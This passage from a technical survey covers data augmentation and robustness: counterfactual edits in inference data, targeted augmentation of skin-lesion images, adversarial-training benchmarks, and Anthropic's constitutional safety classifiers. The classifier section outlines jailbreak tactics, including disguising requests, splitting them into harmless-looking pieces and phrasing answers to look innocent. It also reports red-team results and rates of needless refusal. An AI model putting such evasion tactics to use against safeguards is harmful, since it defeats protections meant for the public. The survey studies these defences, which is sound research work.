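Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reused the inference data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MNLI, which draws its sentences from ten sources. The model did better than when trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, so the edits helped only as additional data.

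RoBERTa did worse when trained with the edited pairs than without them on one standard robustness test, which appends "and false is not true" to a sentence without changing its meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened a link between negation words and contradiction. The set with edits also had fewer distinct four-word sequences than the unedited set of the same size (42,500 compared with 60,200), because a minimally edited sentence repeats most of the original. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in collecting edits if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier work indicates.

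Joshi and He explain this with the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from a description of a lady and two children eating pizza. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the label becomes contradiction. Every other word now appears once under each label, so a simple classifier would learn from this pair that only the verb matters. It would then miss the contradiction in a sentence about *three* children eating something, although the number matters just as much.

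A linear model makes the reason clear. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $x_u$ be a feature that the editors leave alone, with mean $y\mu$ in the original data. An edited example has the opposite label but keeps the old value of the feature. In a set that is half original and half edited, the average product of label and feature is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_u] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu = 0$$

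and the classifier stops using the feature. This is the intended result if $x_u$ is an accident such as genre. But the calculation is the same if $x_u$ is a meaningful feature that the editors happened not to change. Joshi and He proved that when the edited features carry too little of the information about the label, the classifier can end up worse than with no edits at all.

One experiment trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of a single type of edit at a time. After training on inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other examples of inserted words but only 55.0% on examples of negation. After training on unedited data, it scored 74.9% and 69.3% respectively. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the same number of training examples covered more types of edit.

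Several other findings fit this account. On MNLI, the edited data beat unedited data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. This is presumably because a larger unedited set varies in more meaningful ways, while the editors keep making the same kinds of change. BERT gained half a point from the edits and RoBERTa lost almost four. On sentence pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with the edits and 63.3% without, which supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion.

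The explanation is convincing for inference, and it may also account for the better results on sentiment, which Joshi and He did not test. To reverse a long review, a worker usually has to change several opinions, so one edited review covers more of the relevant features than an edited one-line sentence. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, defends the approach. Joshi and He agree that the edited words are the right ones, but the problem is the words that nobody edits.

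Language models can now write the edits. *COFFEQA* (2026) traces the progression from human editors to purpose-built generators and then to prompted language models. Machine-written edits are cheaper, and they need not be minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes, which produced more natural and varied reviews and in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than the hand-made edits did. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to change the kinds of words that matter most for the label, then trains the classifier to represent the original and edited versions differently. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits written by language models generally improved robustness across languages on SIB200, a topic-classification set, as measured on human-edited examples. Machine-written edits remove the objection about cost, but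 they help with coverage only if the model varies its edits more than human editors do.

### Moving a sentence towards the boundary

Instead of asking for a different label, one can aim for a sentence about which the classifier is undecided. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime*, do this in a latent space, much as LADDER does for images:

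1. Train an encoder that turns a sentence into a latent vector $z$, together with a classifier that predicts the label from $z$.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from $z$.
3. Move $z$ towards the boundary in several small steps.
4. Decode the result into a new sentence.
5. Run the classifier on the new sentence and use its prediction as a soft label.

Each step in the latent space is

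$$z^{(n)} = z^{(n-1)} - \lambda \nabla_z L\big(C(z^{(n-1)}), \bar{y}\big)$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $\lambda$ is the step size and $\bar{y}$ gives every class the same probability. PGD raises the loss on the correct label, whereas this update lowers the loss on a tie between all classes.

Without some randomness, the decoder tends to reproduce the original sentence. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude the most likely next words when the probabilities suggest that the choice matters little for the meaning. This beat ordinary random sampling from the most likely words by only 0.3 to 1.1 points on three data sets.

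The method is meant for small training sets. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent when Jin and colleagues kept 1% or 10% of each data set. GPT3-MIX, the strongest alternative on most of the smallest sets, prompts GPT-3 to write new examples with soft labels.

| Task | 1%: no added data | 1%: GPT3-MIX | 1%: Jin and colleagues | 10%: no added data | 10%: GPT3-MIX | 10%: Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
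| Sentiment, two classes (SST2) | 82.0 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 90.5 |
| Sentiment, five classes (SST5) | 26.5 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 44.4 | 43.0 | 49.5 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 61.7 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 73.4 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Question type, six classes (TREC6) | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 70.0 | 86.2 | 84.6 | 81.6 | – | 87.7 |

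Jin and colleagues' method did better than training without added data in all twelve cases, by 6.8 points on average. GPT3-MIX beat it in four of the six tasks with 1% of the data and in none of the five comparisons with 10%. This is plausible because knowledge from outside the data set should matter most when the data set is tiny. Part of the gain from Jin and colleagues' method may come from its encoder and decoder rather than from targeting the boundary. They are T5-large, a much bigger model than the BERT classifier, and soft labels can pass on some of what a bigger model has learned.

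The choice of label had a large effect on TREC6. Accuracy was 67.0% without added data, 51.3% when the new sentences kept their original hard labels, and 68.2% when they had soft labels. On the two-class tasks, accuracy with hard and soft labels differed by less than two points. The original label can be wrong because the generated sentence can have a different meaning. One enthusiastic review ended by promising readers a treat, but the decoded version promised them "hatred". Its soft label was 75% positive, which may still be too high.

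Jin and colleagues also tested TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for close substitutes until the prediction changes. On SUBJ, accuracy under attack was 36% for their method, 22% for simple random edits and 8% for GPT3-MIX. On IMDb the figures were 6%, 0% and 2%. All six figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 texts per test, so the 6% on IMDb may represent only three reviews. They did not report accuracy under attack for a classifier trained without added data. The method clearly helps accuracy when data are scarce, but the evidence that it makes classifiers robust is weak.

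### Varying one chosen feature

Kaushik and colleagues edit the parts of a text that determine its label and leave the rest unchanged. When the irrelevant feature that misleads a classifier is already known, it is simpler to do the opposite, varying that feature at random and keeping the label. The feature then appears equally often with every class, so it no longer helps the classifier predict the label. In geometric terms, changing the feature no longer moves a text across the decision boundary.

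Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied this idea for classifiers that have to work in new places, such as those that identify species in photographs from wildlife cameras. The background differs from one camera to the next, and a classifier that has memorized particular backgrounds fails at a new site. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps identify the species at any site. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only the misleading features and keeping those that differ between places but remain informative.

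Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, worked with photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. In a hand-checked sample of about 4,000 images, black frames appeared around 26% of the malignant cases and 5% of the benign ones. The frames come from the instrument and have no medical meaning. During training, the researchers pasted a randomly scaled and rotated frame onto each image with probability $p$, without changing its label. They did the same with ruler marks.

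To measure the remaining bias, they pasted a frame or ruler onto every test image and counted how many predictions changed. The test frames differed from the training frames. The table compares ordinary training with $p = 0.5$ for three kinds of image network. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, balances missed cases against false alarms and is calculated on unaltered test images.

| Inserted feature | Network | Predictions changed, ordinary (%) | Predictions changed, p = 0.5 (%) | F1, ordinary | F1, p = 0.5 |
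|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | DenseNet | 25.6 | 0.7 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Frame | EfficientNet | 6.7 | 4.1 | 86.6 | 79.1 |
| Frame | Vision transformer | 66.6 | 2.1 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Ruler | DenseNet | 1.9 | 1.2 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| Ruler | EfficientNet | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| Ruler | Vision transformer | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88.9 | 80.3 |

Before the treatment, a black frame changed two thirds of the vision transformer's predictions, always from benign to malignant. Afterwards it changed about one in fifty, and the F1 score rose slightly. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues call the loss in accuracy negligible, which is true of most rows but not all. EfficientNet lost more than seven points with frames, and over 13 with $p = 1$. The vision transformer lost more than eight points with rulers.

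The reason is not obvious. A classifier that ignores frames should lose some accuracy when the test images contain the same bias as the training images, because it no longer uses a clue that works on that test set. But DenseNet lost no accuracy with the same frames. Every network trained for only five epochs, so some of the differences may be noise or may have arisen because EfficientNet needed more training.

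In the photographs of faces, men were almost eight times as likely as women to wear glasses. After ordinary training, pasting glasses onto test images changed 6.9% of EfficientNet's predictions. Training with $p = 0.5$ reduced this to 2.4% without lowering F1. The method's main limit is that someone has to identify the misleading feature first and be able to imitate it.

### Teaching a filter both sides of the boundary

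Safety filters for language models combine all of these problems. A filter is a classifier that reads a user's request, or the model's answer, and decides whether to block it. Attackers try to get past it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The attackers have no perturbation budget, because they can rewrite a request in any way that still gets a useful answer. Developers therefore can't compute a robust accuracy, and rely on people and programs that try to break the filter.

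Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained filters for Anthropic's Claude models almost entirely on generated text. They start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry. The training data then come from the following steps:

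1. Have a language model without safety training write requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by wrapping them in known styles of jailbreak.
3. Have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and add these.
4. Add large collections of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

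The forbidden examples move the boundary outward to include disguised requests, and the permitted ones keep it from including the rest of chemistry. This is the role helper examples play for images, except that here the opposing labels are correct. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting needless refusals.

The disguises in step 2 don't change an example's label, and the prototype's training set included disguised versions of both harmless and harmful examples. If only harmful requests had been translated or oddly formatted, the filter could have learned to block requests for their format, the same problem as with black frames.

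With the rate of needless refusals held constant, filters generally caught more attacks when they were larger, or when they were trained on more examples or a wider range of the transformations used to disguise attacks. Diversity also mattered in Joshi and He's work on edits and Li and Spratling's work on images.

### What the filters block, and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to try to jailbreak the prototype into answering ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 per successful report. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that extracted detailed answers to all ten. But the decision boundary was so far out that the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made the product useless.

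A second version, built to block questions about chemical weapons, was usable. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks on ten questions, including 5,681 attempts that used disguises absent from its training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the share of successful attacks fell from 86% for the unfiltered model to 4.4%. The filter refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computing. The long human test and the low refusal rate come from different systems, so they can't be combined into a single claim.

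Later tests showed that attackers could exploit classifiers that read each side of a conversation separately. They could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model phrase its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This takes more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads activations the guarded model already computes, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

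The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
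| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computation. Anthropic puts its overhead at about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The system is probably also more robust, but this is less certain because the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

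Nobody has found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours of attempts. Four of the attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. The prototype's clean record therefore did not extend to a version that refused far less. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

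### Needless refusal as a misplaced boundary

A filter needlessly refuses a harmless request when the request falls on the harmful side of its decision boundary. Raising the score at which the filter blocks requests reduces these refusals, but it shifts the whole boundary towards the harmful side, which lets more attacks through. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals under fixed limits, including a limit for OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

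Better training data can instead change the boundary's shape so that both kinds of error fall, as seems to have happened with the prototype. Sharma and colleagues rebuilt it under the same rules about forbidden content, with a much longer list of permitted topics, more varied data and new thresholds. Refusals of ordinary traffic fell from about 44% to 1.74%, and a sample of the attacks from the human test also succeeded less often. Evidently, much of the original refusal rate was unnecessary for security. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the attackers had been working against the old one. The rebuild also changed several things at once, so the longer list may explain only part of the improvement.

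The average refusal rate also doesn't show which kinds of conversation are refused most often. Most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry and lie far from the decision boundary. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did. A chemistry student may therefore be refused much more often than the average rates of 0.38% or 0.05%.

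The refusal rate has also fallen by less since 2025 than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with an earlier 0.38%, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and so represents about 19 refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the earlier design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused slightly less traffic than the final system.

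Cunningham and colleagues also addressed a source of false alarms in the labels. A filter has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training conversation has only one label, for the whole. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one later turns harmful. The shared opening then has the label "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, and ordinary training pushes the filter towards a probability of 50% on a passage that is entirely harmless. Their loss for the probe gives each position $t$ the weight

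$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's harmfulness score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $\tau = 1$ and only two positions, scored −3 and 2, the first gets 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The innocent opening of a harmful conversation therefore hardly affects training. In a harmless conversation, by contrast, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly. With refusals held at 0.1% on a public set of conversations, both the averaging and the weighting reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best.

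None of these filters was trained on examples chosen by their distance from the current boundary. Cunningham and colleagues list such targeting as future work, suggesting synthetic examples that would teach a filter exactly where the intended boundary lies. But pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ in one phrase could train a filter to rely on that phrase and ignore everything else, as happened with the edited verbs in natural language inference. The pairs would need to differ in many ways, and someone would have to label each request harmful or harmless, which is hardest for the requests closest to the boundary.

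## How the methods compare under strong attacks

Published comparisons of image classifiers are easy to misread, even though these classifiers, unlike safety filters, are tested with a fixed perturbation budget and a standard test, AutoAttack. The clearest example is GAIRAT, a method that gives extra weight to training images near the decision boundary.

### GAIRAT under PGD and under AutoAttack

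*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* compares GAIRAT with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-34-10 for both. GAIRAT had higher robust accuracy under 20-step PGD (67.3% versus 57.5%) but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack (46.4% versus 54.0%).

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under PGD and under the attacks that make up AutoAttack. It includes ARoW, which the same paper proposes, for comparison.

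| Attack | How it searches | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss, fixed steps | 67.27 | 58.38 |
| APGD | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss, self-adjusting steps | 63.14 | 56.07 |
| APGD-DLR | Gradient of a loss built on the gap between the top scores | 46.48 | 55.17 |
| FAB | Looks for the nearest boundary point | 49.35 | 56.69 |
| Square | Random changes, no gradients | 55.19 | 63.50 |

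Square uses only the network's outputs, so it should be the weakest of the five attacks, and against ARoW it is. Against GAIRAT, however, it lowers accuracy by 12 points more than PGD does, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples.

This is usually called gradient masking, which the paper describes as a gradient so close to zero that PGD can't follow it. Masking seems to be only part of the explanation here, because APGD and APGD-DLR both follow gradients and differ mainly in the loss, yet their results are almost 17 points apart. GAIRAT's gradients are usable, but with the cross-entropy loss they point in a poor direction.

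A likely reason is that GAIRAT's scores lie close together. The cross-entropy gradient pushes an image towards every rival class in proportion to that class's probability. If the correct class scores 1.0, the strongest rival 0.8 and the eight other classes 0.5 each, the strongest rival gets only 14% of the push, and the rest goes to classes that the image is less likely to reach. If all the scores were ten times larger, the strongest rival's share would be 72%.

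Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the scores by ten inside the attack and left the classifier unchanged. GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on plain adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. Running PGD for 200 finer steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have exposed this weakness.

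*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* concedes that GAIRAT resists some attacks better than others, and argues that this is to be expected of a defence trained on one attack. The argument is weak, because plain adversarial training also trains only on PGD, yet it loses 3.5 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while GAIRAT loses 21.

Some of GAIRAT's weakness is real, not just an artifact of measurement. According to *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), reweighting methods like GAIRAT end up with smaller logit margins on both the important images and those they give little weight. The paper also compared logit margins with the slope of the scores, much like the distance approximation of Elsayed and colleagues. By this measure, most of the reweighting methods left more images within possible reach of an attack than plain adversarial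 training did.

Its method keeps the usual loss for most images. For the 40% with the smallest logit margins, it uses a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which increases the margins faster. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.4%, with about the same clean accuracy. Under the same attack, GAIRAT reached 37.7% and MAIL 39.6%. Emphasizing exposed images can therefore improve accuracy even under a strong attack, but the gain is far smaller than GAIRAT's apparent gain under PGD.

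### Checkpoints and weight averaging

Because of robust overfitting, the choice of epoch matters almost as much as the choice of attack. In GAIRAT's own paper, the method leads plain adversarial training under PGD by 7.0 points when both are evaluated at their last epoch, and by 5.9 points when both are evaluated at their best. GAIRAT's last epoch is only 1.8 points above the best epoch of plain adversarial training.

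Friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after the label flips, loses more from the change. The same paper tested it with a stronger version of PGD that restarts five times. At the last epoch, its clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. At the best epoch, its clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher, but its robust accuracy was 5.1 points lower. The loss looked small at the last epoch because plain adversarial training had overfitted by then.

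*One-vs-the-Rest Loss* and the ARoW paper both used test images to choose the best epoch, which slightly inflates their scores. The choice also usually relies on ten-step PGD, which favours epochs that resist PGD in particular. With a method like GAIRAT, this could select the epoch at which PGD misses the most adversarial examples.

Some additions are unrelated to where the training points go. The most common is weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average over the later part of training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in per cent, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

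| Method | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.35 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 53.16 | 54.31 |
| HAT | 53.38 | 54.63 |
| ARoW | 52.95 | 55.21 |
| MART | 50.95 | 48.94 |

HAT leads in the first column and ARoW in the second. Plain adversarial training with weight averaging is more robust than HAT without weight averaging. A paper that used weight averaging for its own method, but copied an older HAT result obtained without it, could therefore report an improvement over HAT without contributing a new idea.

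### The 2026 comparison on CIFAR-100

The April 2026 paper on RAAT by Wang and colleagues collects results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and the usual budget of 8/255. The table shows six of its rows, in per cent. The paper reports the plain mean for the copied methods and RAAT, and the other summary figures follow from the two accuracies.

| Method | Origin of the figures | Clean | AutoAttack | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
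|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Rerun | 56.56 | 25.02 | 40.79 | 34.69 |
| MMA | Copied | 60.60 | 18.40 | 39.50 | 28.23 |
| GAIRAT | Copied | 58.43 | 17.54 | 37.99 | 26.98 |
| MAIL | Copied | 60.74 | 22.44 | 41.59 | 32.77 |
| HAT | Copied | 59.19 | 23.75 | 41.47 | 33.90 |
| RAAT | Own method, run by its inventors | 58.53 | 25.65 | 42.09 | 35.67 |

In the 2026 paper's figures, GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and HAT have higher clean accuracy but lower robustness than plain adversarial training, and only RAAT improves both. However, the figures for the other four methods are copied from other laboratories that used different settings, so the comparison is not like for like. The GAIRAT and MAIL figures come from the 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced MAIL, which used a tenth of RAAT's initial learning rate and seven times its weight decay. The MMA figures match a run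 in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss*, which used PreActResNet-18 instead of ResNet-18. The HAT figures presumably come from the original publication by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, since the 2026 paper names only original papers and the MAIL paper as its sources, and HAT is newer than MAIL.

Each laboratory also ran its own baseline, so subtracting the plain adversarial training result from the same study gives a fairer comparison. The next table shows these differences for CIFAR-100, in percentage points. The HAT values come from the ARoW paper's run, which used a larger network and weight averaging for both methods.

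| Method | Study | Change in clean accuracy | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | MAIL paper | −1.7 | −7.2 |
| GAIRAT | *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| MAIL | MAIL paper | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| MAIL | *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* | −6.5 | −7.0 |
| Friendly adversarial training | MAIL paper | +6.6 | −3.9 |
| MMA | *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* | +7.6 | −5.3 |
| HAT | ARoW paper | −1.8 | +0.8 |
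| RAAT | RAAT paper | +2.0 | +0.6 |

GAIRAT no longer gains any clean accuracy. MAIL's apparent gain of 4.2 points shrinks to 0.6 in its inventors' tests and becomes a large loss in tests by others. MMA and friendly adversarial training gain a lot of clean accuracy but lose robustness. HAT moves in the opposite direction to what the copied figures suggest.

The baselines range from 53.0% to 60.1% clean accuracy on networks of about the same size, which is wider than the spread of clean accuracy in the 2026 table. The RAAT paper includes two versions of MAIL, with clean accuracies of 60.7% and 46.5%. The lower figure is from a second comparison, with PreActResNet-18, that uses the figures from *One-vs-the-Rest Loss*.

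RAAT has only a small advantage. Its nearest competitor among the rerun methods, the earlier one that trains for consistent predictions on two versions of an image, has the same clean accuracy and reaches 25.4% under AutoAttack. The difference of 0.26 points is no larger than the variation between runs. With a WRN-28-10, RAAT still leads plain adversarial training by half a point under AutoAttack but no longer has an advantage in clean accuracy, and the earlier consistency method is almost a point more accurate on clean images.

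In that paper's most convincing test, Wang and colleagues held the additions fixed by building RAAT on ReBAT, a method that already uses weight averaging. Clean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.9%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 27.6% to 28.1%. These gains are smaller than those in the field's headline tables, but they are much easier to attribute to RAAT.

### Plain mean or harmonic mean

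To rank methods that trade one accuracy for the other, researchers often combine the two into one number. With clean accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $r$, the usual choices are

$$\text{plain mean} = \frac{a + r}{2} \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2ar}{a + r}$$

RAAT ranks first of the six methods by both the plain mean and the harmonic mean. Switching from the plain mean to the harmonic mean moves MAIL from second to fourth and plain adversarial training from fourth to second.

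A point of clean accuracy and a point of robust accuracy raise the plain mean equally. The harmonic mean rises more when the lower of the two improves. For small changes, a point of robust accuracy raises it $(a/r)^2$ times as much as a point of clean accuracy, where $a$ is clean accuracy and $r$ is robust accuracy. This ratio is about five for plain adversarial training in this table. MAIL has 4.2 points more clean accuracy than plain adversarial training and 2.6 points less robust accuracy, so its plain mean is higher but its harmonic mean is lower.

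The choice of mean also affects the claim that RAAT beats all nine published methods in the 2026 paper's comparison. It does so by the plain mean, the only measure reported there. By the harmonic mean, RAAT scores 35.7, below temporal ensembling at 35.9 and ADR, a method that softens labels, at 36.0. (According to the paper, the competing methods usually include additions such as weight averaging, whereas RAAT here does not.) Even by the plain mean, RAAT scores below two methods when their scores are calculated from the MAIL paper's figures: friendly adversarial training, which the comparison leaves out, at 43.8, and TRADES at 42.8.

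Of the two, only the plain mean has an obvious practical meaning. If an attacker tampers with a share $q$ of the inputs, the classifier gets

$$(1 - q)\,a + q\,r$$

of them right, and the plain mean is the case $q = 1/2$. An ordinary network with about 79% clean accuracy and no robustness has a plain mean of 39.5, level with MMA and above GAIRAT. It would beat all six methods in the table as long as attackers tampered with fewer than about 44% of inputs. The harmonic mean gives the same network a score of zero.

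So neither formula determines which classifier to use. Someone who expects attacks to be rare but serious should weight mistakes under attack by the harm they would do, instead of using a formula's weight.

### Why a curve is fairer than a point

Like TRADES, most of these methods have a parameter that sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and a single published result covers only one setting. If a new method has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than TRADES, it may be no better than TRADES with less weight on robustness. Training each method at several settings and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy lets readers compare robustness at equal clean accuracy, and clean accuracy at equal robustness.

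The ARoW paper varied the setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, TRADES at its usual setting had 82.4% clean accuracy and 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. ARoW had 85.3% and 49.7% at its lowest setting, and 82.5% and 51.3% at its highest. Compared with TRADES, that is almost three more points of clean accuracy at about the same robustness, or 1.7 more points of robustness at about the same clean accuracy, so the improvement is visible without combining the two into a summary measure. With a larger network, the paper also varied the setting for TRADES and HAT, and ARoW's curve of robustness against clean accuracy lay above both of theirs.

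Which setting ranks best can depend on an arbitrary choice of summary measure. In the same results, the plain mean of clean and robust accuracy is highest at the lowest of ARoW's six settings, while the harmonic mean is highest at the highest setting. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* adds diagonal lines of equal clean plus robust accuracy to its plot. Ranking by these lines is equivalent to ranking by the plain mean, but readers can still use the points without the lines.

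Each point on a curve requires a full training run. The other pitfalls remain, so every point needs the same strong attack, the same rule for choosing the epoch and the same additions. Curves can also cross, in which case one method is better at high clean accuracy and the other at high robustness.

A method that gives up robust accuracy for clean accuracy should do better than choosing at random, for each input, whether an ordinary network or a robust one answers. The clean accuracy of this random mix is a weighted average of the two networks' clean accuracies. If the attacker can't predict the choice, the mix's average robust accuracy is at least the robust network's share of the answers multiplied by its robust accuracy. Mixing the MAIL paper's baseline with an ordinary network that has 79% clean accuracy, to match the clean accuracy of friendly adversarial training, guarantees about 16%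 robust accuracy. Friendly adversarial training clearly beats this, with 20.9%. MMA has a smaller advantage, with 18.4% compared with 16.8% for a mix that uses the baseline from its own study.

### Blending a standard and a robust model

A coin ignores how sure each network is. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, use that information by mixing the two networks' output probabilities, with no added training points. In its simplest form, the blend is

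$$p(x) = (1 - w)\, p_{\text{std}}(x) + w\, p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{std}}$ comes from the standard network, $p_{\text{rob}}$ from the robust one, and $w$ is the robust network's weight.

Under attack, the standard network may give a wrong class a probability of 100%. The blend is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than $(1-w)/w$, which is about 0.67 when $w = 0.6$. At that weight, if the robust network gives the correct class 80% and the wrong class 5%, the blend gives them 48% and 43%, and the attack fails.

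On a clean image that the robust network gets wrong, it might give 35% to the correct class and 45% to a rival. If the standard network gives them 95% and 5%, the blend gives them 59% and 29% and corrects the mistake. Blending therefore works best when the robust network is confident where it is right, even under attack, and unsure where it is wrong. Bai and colleagues identify this difference in confidence as the key to the improvement.

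They also train a third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, to choose the mixture for each image. The system can then rely more on the standard network for clean images and more on the robust network for suspicious ones. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. At submission, it was the second most robust CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy was ten percentage points higher than any other model's there.

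These figures are far higher than any in the 2026 table, but much of the difference must come from the networks inside the blend. The blend's clean accuracy exceeds even the 79% of an ordinary network of the kind used for the smaller comparisons. Isolating the effect of blending would require comparing the blend with its own robust component, just as MAIL has to be compared with the baseline from its own study.

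Blending also depends on adversarial training to produce the robust network, and any method that improves that network's decision boundary can improve the blend. Blending adds flexibility because, with a fixed mixture, one can change $w$ after training and trace a whole curve of clean accuracy against robustness from a single pair of networks. However, every prediction requires running both networks, plus the mixing network in the adaptive version.

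As with DUCAT's dummy classes, a system that combines outputs needs to be tested with an attack designed for the combination. Bai and colleagues tested their system with an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack. Adaptive testing is especially important for their system because an attacker who can make the mixing network misidentify an adversarial image as clean can shift the decision towards the network with no robustness.
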